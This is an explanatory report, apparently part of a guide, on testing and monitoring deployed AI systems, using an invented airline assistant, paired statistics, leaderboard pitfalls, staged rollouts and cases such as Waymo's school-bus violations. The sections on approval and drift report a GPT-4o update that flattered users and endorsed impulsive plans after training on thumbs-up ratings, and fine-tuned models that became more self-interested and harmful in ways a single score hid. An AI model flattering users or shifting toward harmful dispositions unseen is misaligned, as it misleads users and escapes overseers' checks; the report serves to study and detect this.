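Replaying a conversation is harder when the assistant can act. The invented airline can't let an untested candidate issue real refunds, and a booking from March will have changed by June. The airline could restore a copy of the March booking and let the candidate change the copy. But if the candidate checks something the old assistant never looked up, such as seats on a partner airline, there may be no record of what the answer would have been.

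OpenAI's solution is to have another model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used its programming agent, Codex. They gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. A separate model saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to choose the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

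That is good evidence that the simulation looks realistic to a model, but weaker evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because a plausible but wrong tool reply could lead the candidate to act differently than it would in real use.

### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each of three newer models, the team regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

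The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would show more of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, and that reasoning helps graders detect deception. When graders couldn't see the reasoning, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

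WildChat is therefore good enough for a rough outside check on a general chatbot. It would be much less useful for the invented airline, whose passengers ask about particular fares and bookings. An airline without its own logs would do better to run a small trial with real passengers and replay those conversations.

### One failure in ten million

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, testers would need to simulate about 30 million. A grader that wrongly flagged one good reply in 10,000 would also raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real failure.

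The invented airline would take more than eight years to handle ten million conversations, so it might reasonably accept this risk unless the failure were catastrophic. A model that handles a billion conversations a day would fail this way about 100 times daily.

Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results, but testers can do this only if they have some idea which ones are risky. Old conversations also can't show what happens when a system gains a new ability. If the airline gives its assistant a tool for booking hotels, replaying more of its old logs won't reveal how the tool fails, because they contain no conversations in which passengers used it.

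## Comparing a deployed model with the alternatives

The invented airline's managers need more than an accurate forecast of an assistant's failure rate to decide whether to use it. If the assistant fails 8% of the time, whether they should keep or replace it depends on whether any affordable alternative fails less often. The managers have to decide what to compare the assistant with and test both under the same conditions.

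### Choosing the alternative

The alternative might be the assistant's previous version, a rival model, a simpler method, a trained person, or no automation at all. The same 92% looks good beside some of these and poor beside others:

| Alternative (invented airline) | Right answers | How an assistant at 92% compares |
|---|---|---|
| Its previous version | 90% | Slightly better |
| A cheaper rival model | 88% | Better, at a higher price |
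| A web form for baggage allowances | 99% of baggage questions | Probably worse on those questions |
| Trained staff, for callers who reach them | 96% | Worse |
| The telephone queue, counting everyone who calls | 86% | Better |

The last two rows describe the same staff, who answer 96% of questions correctly. One caller in ten hangs up before reaching them, so only 86% of callers get a right answer. The managers need the 96% figure to judge whether the assistant is as good as a trained person, and the 86% figure to decide whether to close the chat window and send everyone to the telephone. The web form can't replace the assistant, but the comparison suggests that the assistant should send baggage questions to the form.

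The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from government bodies in nine countries and the EU, says that a baseline such as human performance helps readers tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor, but that the baseline must itself be statistically sound. If the invented airline's staff had answered only 30 test questions and got 29 right, the Wilson interval for their accuracy would run from 83% to 99%, which is too wide to show whether they were better than the assistant.

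Staff could also check the assistant's drafts before passengers see them. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to help a person but not to work alone. To test the assistant as an aid to staff, the airline would compare staff who have it with staff who don't.

### A paired comparison on 400 conversations

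Suppose the airline is considering replacing its current assistant, A, with a version built on the cheaper rival model, B. Its testers run both on the same 400 conversations, and staff grade the results.

| Invented comparison | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 338 | 30 | 368 |
| A wrong | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| Total | 352 | 48 | 400 |

A is right in 92% of conversations and B in 88%, a gap of four percentage points. The simplest way to get a margin of error is to combine the standard errors of the two separate scores:

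SE_unpaired = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

This gives 2.1 points, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.1 to 8.1 points. It includes zero, so on this analysis the two assistants might be equally accurate.

A paired comparison uses the difference in each conversation instead. The difference is +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. With b conversations won only by A, c won only by B, and n in total,

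SE_paired = √( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n )

With b = 30 and c = 14, the standard error is 1.65 points and the interval runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points. The interval excludes zero, so the data favour A. In a month of 100,000 conversations, the airline would have between about 800 and 7,200 fewer failures with A.

The unpaired formula is meant for assistants tested on different conversations, where one might have drawn more hard ones by chance. Here both had the same conversations, so neither could be unlucky in that way. Miller shows how the two formulas are related:

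SE_paired² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation

The correlation between the two sets of marks is usually positive, because even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions. In the airline's test the correlation is 0.40, and pairing removes about 40% of the variance. To get equally precise results from separate samples, the testers would need about 660 conversations for each assistant.

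McNemar's test also uses only the disagreements. If A and B were equally accurate, each of the 44 disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14 would happen about 2% of the time. Staff should also read those 44 conversations, because the score doesn't show whether A's 30 wins were about seat preferences and B's 14 about visas.

Miller invents an example in which a table of scores is misleading. One model beats another by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of maths problems, but loses by 3.1 points on a programming test and 2.7 points on MGSM. Someone counting wins would choose the second model. But paired confidence intervals, corrected for MGSM's translated questions, show that only the first model's lead on MATH is distinguishable from chance. The programming test has just 164 questions, so even a three-point gap could be due to chance.

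### How many inputs a comparison needs

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real gap of a given size. Testers should calculate it before they start grading, since a test that is too small will probably be inconclusive. For 80% power, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, Miller's formula for the number of inputs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / gap²

where V is the variance of the per-input differences, which testers can estimate from earlier results. For A and B, it is about 0.11. If the assistants keep disagreeing on 11% of conversations, the invented airline would need:

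| Real gap in accuracy | Shared conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 4 points | about 530 |
| 2 points | about 2,150 |
| 1 point | about 8,600 |

With 400 conversations, the airline had only about a 68% chance of detecting a real gap of four points. Detecting a one-point gap would take staff about 3,100 hours if they spent 10.8 minutes on each assistant's handling of each conversation. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

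Testers with few questions can run each one several times. As with a single score, this shrinks only part of the variance:

V = ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B

Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' chances of success. Each of the other terms is one model's run-to-run variance divided by its number of runs. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

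A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two systems are equally good. This matters when the alternative is cheaper, because a small test that finds "no significant difference" will always seem to favour it. The airline should decide beforehand how much accuracy it would give up, say two points, and choose B only if the whole interval lies within that limit. In the airline's test, B could be as much as 7.2 points worse, so B doesn't qualify.

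### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing many models increases the risk of a false alarm, just as comparing many subgroups does. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a 2024 table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. The analysis compared all 36 pairs of models using Holm's method, which sorts the p-values (each the chance of a gap at least that large if the two models were equally good) from smallest to largest. The method compares the smallest with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

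Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, failed this test, though each would have counted as significant if it had been the only comparison. Three is an upper limit because a paired test might have confirmed some of those gaps. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because only the models' total scores were public. According to Princeton's comment, NIST's draft guidance recommends that testers consider publishing results for each question, which would let others run the paired test.

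If the comparison of A with B had been one of five, the strictest threshold under Holm's method would have been 1%, and a p-value of 2% would not have passed. The airline can avoid the correction by naming its main comparison before anyone sees the results. If it tries several models and keeps the one that scores best, it should confirm the result on new conversations, as it would for a weak subgroup.

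### Fair conditions

In January 2026, NIST announced a draft of voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March. In early December, its news list showed no final version.

The network's guide builds on NIST's draft and distinguishes between how testers produce outputs and how they grade them. Testers should always grade every model with the same criteria and the same graders. An imperfect grader will then usually shrink the measured gap between two models without reversing it, if it makes the same kinds of mistake on both.

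Whether to use the same prompt for every model depends on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose the invented airline's engineers have spent a year adjusting the system prompt to suit A. Testing B with that prompt shows what would happen if they switched models and changed nothing else, which is useful if the airline needs an emergency replacement during an outage at A's supplier. But it is a poor test of B as a long-term choice, since B might do much better with instructions written for it.

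For the long-term choice, the engineers should tune the prompt for each model, spend a similar amount of time and money on both, and record what they tried. Otherwise, B might win only because somebody worked harder on its prompt.

The network's guide says that tuning on the data used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests setting aside two to five examples for exploration, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, though it says the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. If the airline split its 400 conversations this way and kept 100 for the final test, the margin of error on the gap would double to about 6.5 points. The airline has 100,000 conversations a month, so it can use others for tuning and keep all 400 for the test.

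Replaying past conversations can also favour the current assistant, since B has to continue what A began. The testers can instead start each conversation from the passenger's first message and have a program play the passenger for both assistants. Only a live comparison would show how real passengers respond to B.

Other settings can give one model an unintended advantage. Raising the "reasoning effort" lets a model work longer before it answers, which usually improves results but costs more. Two companies that offer the same model may also run it differently, for example with less precise numbers to save memory, and get noticeably different results. The guide advises testers to record these settings and to compare a small trial run with the developer's published scores before paying for the full test. A fair comparison for the airline would use the settings it would pay for in use.

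### Contamination and saturation in public rankings

Public benchmark scores are free, so the airline's managers will probably see them before they test anything. These scores can be too high because of contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes the benchmark's questions or answers and the model can repeat memorised answers.

Suppose two models would each get 80% of a benchmark's questions right without having seen any. If one has memorised the answers to a tenth of them, it scores 0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 80%, or 82%. With enough questions, the two-point lead would be statistically significant in a paired comparison, because the model does perform better on this benchmark, but the lead would disappear on questions that neither model has seen. The guide notes that models trained on a benchmark's format may also gain an advantage, and that a model with internet access may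 look up the answers during the test.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. Errors in the answer key make this worse. If 2% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98%, and a model can score higher only by agreeing with some of the mistakes. The order of the top few models may then depend on the faulty questions. A saturated benchmark can still show that a much weaker or cheaper model performs worse than the best ones.

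### How votes become ratings

Some rankings use people's preferences instead of an answer key. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Nobody can run out of fresh questions this way, and no stored answers can leak. A statistical model, usually the Bradley–Terry model, then converts the votes into ratings. On the scale familiar from chess,

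chance that A wins a vote = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A program finds the ratings for all the models that best fit all the votes. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every model would change nothing. A lead of 100 points means that a model should win about 64% of votes against the other, and a lead of 20 points means about 53%. A model can therefore be several places higher in the ranking and still lose almost half the votes.

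Giving a model a single rating also means assuming that it is equally strong on every kind of request. Suppose voters prefer A to B in 60% of casual chats but 40% of questions about fares. If casual chats make up 80% of the votes and questions about fares the rest, A wins 56% overall and leads by 42 rating points. If those shares are reversed, A trails by 42 points. An airline that relied on the first ranking could choose the wrong model for answering its passengers' questions about fares.

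Votes also leave out anything the voter can't see. Someone who asks whether they need a visa may prefer a friendly, confident reply to the correct one because they don't know the rule. The vote records only a small preference, even if the reply they rejected would have saved their trip. It doesn't include the price of each reply either. Ratings are good evidence of which style of reply people like, which matters to an airline, but weak evidence of accuracy on its fare rules.

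### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can improve its leaderboard position by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, alleged that Chatbot Arena allowed this. It reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which they could use to train models to appeal to its voters.

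Chatbot Arena's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading claims. They argued that a company isn't treated unfairly when another chooses to submit more models for testing.

Equal access doesn't remove the statistical problem. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average, by luck. The problem is serious only when the published rating includes the votes the developer used to choose the version, because fresh votes would remove this bias. Fitting a model to the site's voters could also give it a real advantage, which would persist in fresh votes but might not carry over to airline passengers. A buyer should also check that the version in the ranking is the one on sale.

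### Tests that developers can't see

In July 2026, NIST launched a programme of blind tests called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to NIST (2026), organisations submit a task and an unpublished dataset, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models on the hidden data and publishes each model's name and scores, with measures of uncertainty. Developers never receive the test data, so they can't train on it.

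According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, NIST posts the results of every submitted system with the name of the organisation behind it. This makes it harder for a developer to test many versions and report only the best, although the developer could still choose the best version before submitting.

The programme is very new. It started with results from one model on three tests: 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that hold individual electrons), 10,000 on checking variants in human genomes, and 3,000 on recognising public-safety emergencies in images. NIST will accept only a very limited number of additional tests and models in the current phase, but it hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually.

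Keeping test data hidden protects a score from contamination but doesn't make it relevant to a different task. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on these tests should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, and that a result is not an endorsement. For example, an airline would learn little about how a model handles refunds from its score on a test about quantum dots.

The invented airline can use the private conversations it already has as a blind test, which is better for its own purposes. Its contract with each supplier should forbid training on them. The airline should also draw new conversations for each round so that suppliers can't tune their systems to the test.

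### Whether the test measures what its name promises

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability or behaviour it is supposed to measure. A benchmark called "customer service" might mostly reward a model for following a fixed procedure in polite English. Even an uncontaminated and precisely measured high score would then reveal little about how the model treats an angry, stranded passenger who leaves out half the facts.

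The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, tested whether language models steer home buyers of different races towards different areas. Existing benchmarks were not designed to detect that kind of discrimination, so a model could do well on them and still discriminate. NFHA staff also checked the raw outputs and found invented facts and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which other organisations also signed, concludes that testers make the most consequential decisions at the start, when they define what to measure and why.

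The network's guide recommends writing down exactly what the test should measure and what it leaves out, then reading some of the questions to see whether they match that description. It also warns that automation can push testers towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. The airline's testers might check whether a reply quotes the correct fee, because that is easy to automate, but never check whether the passenger could understand the reply.

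When the conversations come from the airline's own traffic and staff grade them against its rules, the test is much closer to the job. The testers still have to decide what counts as a right answer. If they count a conversation as a success whenever the passenger doesn't call back, an assistant that makes people give up will score well.

### A decision table for the airline

Suppose the testers have now collected these monthly figures for the invented airline:

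| Invented airline | Assistant A (current) | Assistant B (cheaper) | Staff by telephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers who get a right answer | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| Right answers in the worst-served languages | 67% (± 9 points) | 78% (± 8 points) | 70% |
| Wrong visa advice per month | 40 (28 to 57) | 20 (12 to 33) | 10 |
| Running cost per month | $12,000 | $4,000 | $600,000 |
| Typical wait | 9 seconds | 4 seconds | 14 minutes |

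A is the most accurate overall. B is cheaper and faster, does better in the smaller languages, and gives wrong visa advice half as often. Staff make the fewest serious mistakes, but they cost 50 times as much as A, and many callers hang up.

A manager could try to settle the matter by putting a price on each failure:

total = running cost + $5 × ordinary failures + price × wrong visa answers

If a wrong visa answer costs $500, the total is $71,800 for A and $73,900 for B, so A is cheaper. If it costs $1,000, the totals are $91,800 and $83,900, and B is cheaper. The totals are equal at about $605 per wrong answer. The airline cannot determine the cost of a wrong answer by testing, because a passenger turned back at a border may lose a holiday, a job interview or the chance to see a dying relative.

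The calculation is also imprecise. B gives about 20 fewer wrong visa answers a month, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 3 to 37 if the testers used separate samples for the two assistants. The price at which the totals are equal could therefore be anywhere from about $300 to $4,600, even if every other figure is exact.

Passengers who write in smaller languages have little effect on the total. They have 3,000 conversations a month, so B's 11-point advantage prevents about 330 failures, worth only $1,650 at $5 each. The total doesn't include the wait. The managers could put a price on it, but they would then have to decide how many seconds of waiting are as bad as one wrong answer about a visa.

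They can instead set hard limits before looking at the totals, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend for safety. For example, they might require at least 75% correct answers in every language and no more than 30 wrong visa answers a month. Only B's estimates meet both limits, but its intervals extend past them, so the airline would need more conversations to be confident that B meets them.

The table may also leave out the best option. If the airline kept A and sent the 2,000 visa conversations a month to staff, it would spend about $12,000 more and cut wrong visa advice from 40 cases to about 10, or about $400 for each case avoided. But those passengers would wait 14 minutes instead of nine seconds, about 200 of them would hang up, and A would still serve its smaller languages badly.

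## Testing after release and after each change

Suppose the invented airline chooses assistant B after its engineers have written a system prompt for B. The tests so far have used past or made-up conversations, so nobody knows how B will do with live passengers and a busy booking system. The airline can find out in stages, but it has to keep testing afterwards because passengers' requests, the travel rules and the assistant itself will change.

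### Releasing a new version in stages

| Stage (invented airline) | What it can detect | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Crashes, delays, high costs, wrong replies to current requests | Nobody sees B's replies |
| 1% of traffic | Frequent or severe faults, such as a broken refund tool | About 1,000 conversations a month |
| Randomized comparison | Smaller differences in accuracy, and what passengers do next | Everyone randomly assigned to B |
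| Full release | Rare failures, and faults that appear only under full load | All passengers |

In shadow running, B receives each live message and writes a reply that only the testers see, while passengers go on talking to A. B runs on the live service, which avoids the mismatches between test and real environments that caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's pre-release forecasts. Engineers have to block B's refund tool so that passengers aren't paid twice, and record what B tried to do with it. Shadow running can't show how passengers would react to B, because they are replying to A.

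With 1% of the traffic, B handles about 33 conversations a day. If it fails badly in one conversation in ten, the airline has a 97% chance of encountering the fault on the first day. For a fault in one conversation in 100, the chance is 28% on the first day and 90% within a week. A fault in one conversation in 2,000 will probably not appear at all during the month.

In a randomized comparison, software assigns each passenger to assistant A or B by chance. Without random assignment, the airline might compare B's first month with A's last, and storms during B's month would make it look worse even if the two were equally good. Assigning passengers instead of conversations keeps one person from using both assistants. The testers can then see whether B's passengers call back more often or miss more flights, which they can't learn from a replay.

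This comparison needs more data than a replay because the two assistants no longer answer the same messages. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 92% to 90%, the airline would need about 3,200 graded conversations for each assistant. Managers should decide beforehand when to check the results. If they check ten times and stop as soon as the difference is statistically significant, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. They may still want to stop early for a serious failure, since a false alarm would then only cause a delay.

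Rollback means returning to the previous version. It works quickly only if the airline has kept that version running, its supplier still offers the old model, and someone has the authority to act at night. Rollback also doesn't undo past actions. If B has paid out 50 wrong refunds, restoring A stops the next one but doesn't recover the money.

### Detecting drift when the right answer is unknown

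After release, a system's accuracy can gradually change, or drift, without producing an error message. The airline may not learn that its visa advice was wrong until a passenger reaches the border three weeks later, if it learns at all. Testers therefore look for indirect signs of errors.

One sign is a change in the inputs. A common measure, the population stability index, compares the share of traffic in each category between two periods:

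index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

When disrupted flights rise from 20% to 60% of the invented airline's conversations, the index is 0.72. A widely used rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large change. The index measures only how much the mix of conversations has changed. The storms also lowered accuracy, but a rush of baggage questions could raise the index just as much without doing so.

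Testers can also watch the outputs, such as the share of conversations that end in a refund or a transfer to staff. A sudden jump may mean the supplier has changed the model, or that passengers are making different requests. To tell these apart, the airline can send the assistant the same set of questions every week.

A model's answers to the same questions can vary even when the model has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore begins with a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model to measure how much they differ by chance. Kaplan then fine-tuned (further trained) two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests. A single score across all the questions would have hidden this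 change because it was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour.

One of Kaplan's models could reason step by step before answering. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share of its training advice grew. Its answers showed almost none of this change with reasoning on until that share reached 90%. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens in use. But the result is a good reason for an airline to repeat its tests if it turns reasoning off to save money.

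A system's accuracy can fall even if its inputs and outputs stay the same. Suppose a country starts requiring visas from travellers who didn't need them before. Passengers ask the same questions and the assistant gives the same replies, which are now wrong. To catch this, someone has to compare the replies with the current rules.

Staff can audit a random sample every month. Suppose past audits have shown that the assistant is 92% accurate. The airline could investigate whenever a sample of 400 scores below 89.3%, the lower end of the range expected by chance. If true accuracy fell to 88%, one month's audit would have about a 79% chance of triggering an investigation. A fall to 91% would usually go unnoticed for much longer, unless testers combined several months' results.

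Complaints take little effort to collect and can expose a fault that no audit has sampled. But passengers report only the errors they notice and care enough about, so a month with few complaints isn't good evidence of high accuracy.

There is little evidence about how well monitoring works. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 37 academic and 57 from elsewhere, such as practitioners' reports. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use. Most of the evidence on generative AI came from vendors' claims and other non-academic sources.

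The review also found that no source covered an entire system. Most monitoring concentrates on the step where the model produces its output, though a bad answer may result from an outdated database. Software does much of the monitoring, but people still do much of the work of choosing what to monitor, investigating alarms and making repairs. The invented airline can check its monitoring by introducing a known fault, such as an outdated baggage rule, into a test copy and measuring how long the alarm takes to go off.

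### Why approval isn't accuracy

Many chatbots let users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which provides far more data than paid graders could. But users often can't tell whether an answer is right, and they sometimes prefer a wrong one. Suppose 5% of the invented airline's conversations come from passengers who want a refund they aren't owed. If the assistant correctly refuses, 30% of them approve, and if it promises the money, 90% do. Switching from an assistant that refuses to one that promises the money raises overall approval by three percentage points and lowers accuracy by five.

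OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had done well on its stored tests, and that the small group of users who tried it in a randomized comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable results. None of the tests used to approve the release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

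The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this weakened another reward that had limited flattery. The randomized comparison also relied partly on users' approval, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to win their approval. Enrolling more users would have measured approval more precisely but would not have fixed this problem. OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the scores are good.

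### Faults that an average conceals

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults that had overlapped in the preceding weeks. The faults were in the software and servers that run Claude, not in its training. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third disrupted the step that selects the next word.

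The routing fault began on 5 August and initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After a routine change to how the company spread requests among servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Once a user's request went to the wrong servers, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others saw nothing wrong.

Anthropic normally used benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and small trial releases. It said its tests missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about, and the faults had different symptoms on different hardware, which made the reports look inconsistent. In response, Anthropic planned more sensitive tests that would run continuously on the live service.

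Such a fault is hard to detect from overall accuracy. Even if all of the misrouted requests, 0.8% of the total, had failed, accuracy would have fallen by at most 0.8 points, well within the margin of error of a 400-conversation audit. Comparing failure rates by server would reveal the fault much sooner. Server, software version and time of day are therefore useful subgroups for monitoring.

In 2026, Anthropic's tests also did not detect the harm done by telling its programming agent to keep replies short. The tests covered the tasks they contained reasonably well, but users also gave the agent other tasks.

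### Turning failures into regression tests

A regression test is a stored test that engineers rerun after each change to see whether something that worked has broken. They should write one for each confirmed failure. At the invented airline, the test would contain the passenger's message, the booking as it stood at the time, the correct outcome and the reason for it. The test should check the outcome, such as the amount refunded, because a correct reply can be worded in many ways.

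A repair can pass a single stored test without fixing the underlying fault. Suppose engineers try to fix the fault with infants, mixed payment and partner airlines by adding an instruction that mentions "a baby on a ticket paid partly with points". The original message now passes, but one about "my 14-month-old" and a travel voucher may still fail. Testers can write such variants by rewording the message, translating it and changing one entry at a time in their scenario table. They should also include bookings to which the new instruction doesn't apply, in case the assistant starts charging infant fees for ten-year-olds. If the engineers never see some of the variants, they can't fit the repair to them.

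Each test needs several runs. If the fault used to appear 30% of the time, an unrepaired assistant has a 70% chance of passing once but only a 3% chance of passing ten times in a row. However, requiring a pass on every test would often reject a sound assistant. If it passes each of 200 tests 99% of the time, it will fail at least one in about 87% of complete runs. The airline could allow no failures on visa advice and refunds, and compare the new version's results with the old version's on all the other tests.

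Small changes to a prompt need testing too, as Commey (2026) shows in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*. He tested five versions of a prompt on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using 30 cases for each of three tasks: extracting data in a fixed format, answering from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions. Stricter output format requirements improved data extraction for both models. But adding general-purpose rules to the user's message cut Qwen's passes on the document task from 26 to 9.

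That drop is much too large to be ordinary variation between runs, though the 30 cases came from a smaller number of handwritten ones and are not fully independent. The models are also small and old, so the result is weak evidence of how often such damage occurs in current systems. But it does show why a team that rewrites a prompt to improve one task should rerun the tests for all the others. The invented assistant's fare answers resemble the document task, and a rule such as "always be helpful" could lead it to answer when the fare database contains nothing relevant.

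Commey suggests storing 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run after every change. If a change breaks 1% of requests at random, a test of 100 cases would miss it about 37% of the time. The stored set also overrepresents old failures, and engineers may tune the assistant to it, so only a fresh random sample of requests will show whether passengers have benefited. When a repair works on that sample, staff can update the written limitations.

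### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, is a well-documented case of violations continuing after a repair. On 22 September 2025, one of its cars in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and an extended stop arm, then drove around it near children getting off. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because the cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) called the likelihood of similar earlier incidents "high".

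The Atlanta case led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its bus cameras. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's drivers had not reported any Waymo cars passing stopped buses, but the video showed that this had been happening since the first week of classes in August.

Waymo installed new software between 5 and 17 November, according to The Washington Times (2025). The district counted five more violations after a letter from Waymo dated 5 November, but cars that hadn't yet received the update might have caused some of them. Later incidents are better evidence of whether the update worked. CBS News quotes a district spokesman as saying that Waymo received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, after the 17 November update.

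Axios reports in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* that Waymo declined to suspend service at school times and said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. In early December, the district supplied seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Two or three more violations followed, the district's transport director told School Transportation News in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering the software of 3,067 vehicles, which it had already updated. By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations in total.

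One of those incidents, on 12 January, shows why testing the driving software alone may not be enough. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how a car stopped for a bus and its software prompted a remote human assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. The deployed system included the assistant and the on-screen question as well as the software. The board is still investigating this and similar incidents in Austin and hasn't determined their probable cause.

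On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo reported completing the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. It also said it would answer the agency's questions, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

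Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the query is not a finding that the repair failed, and that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. The repair could have reduced violations even though most of the incidents came after it. Suppose it halved the rate of violations, and the count covers three school months before the repair and nine after, with the same number of encounters with buses each month. Then 60% of the incidents would still come after the repair. A larger fleet after the repair would raise that share.

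Waymo's record since March is also hard to interpret, because it includes the summer holidays and a citation requires someone to detect the violation. There is no sound comparison with human drivers either. They pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, but they far outnumber Waymo's cars. At least five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. A fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses that each group encountered and the number it passed illegally. Investigators would need Waymo's figures from before and after 17 November, and a record of whether the software or a remote assistant made each wrong decision.

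## How to write limitations down for users

The invented airline can use tests to find where its assistant fails, but passengers and staff can act on the results only if someone explains them. A limitation statement is a written explanation of where and how often a system fails, what the evidence is, and what the user should do.

### From a test result to a statement

Assistant A, which the invented airline used before it switched to B, did worse in Spanish than in English. Suppose the testers drew 100 Spanish and 200 English conversations at random from March 2026 traffic, and staff marked 84 of the Spanish conversations and 188 of the English ones as right.

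The statement starts with the condition, which readers must be able to recognise. Passengers know whether they are writing in Spanish. An engineer might describe the fault more exactly as a failure to match Spanish questions with fare rules stored in English, but passengers couldn't use that description.

The next part describes the failure. The score doesn't show what went wrong, so staff reread the 16 failed conversations. The assistant had quoted a wrong fee or deadline in nine, misunderstood the request in three, and refused a request it should have handled in four. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) warn in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* that many fairness audits silently discard refusals. If the airline did the same, its failure rate would fall from 16% to 12.5%, even though four passengers got no help.

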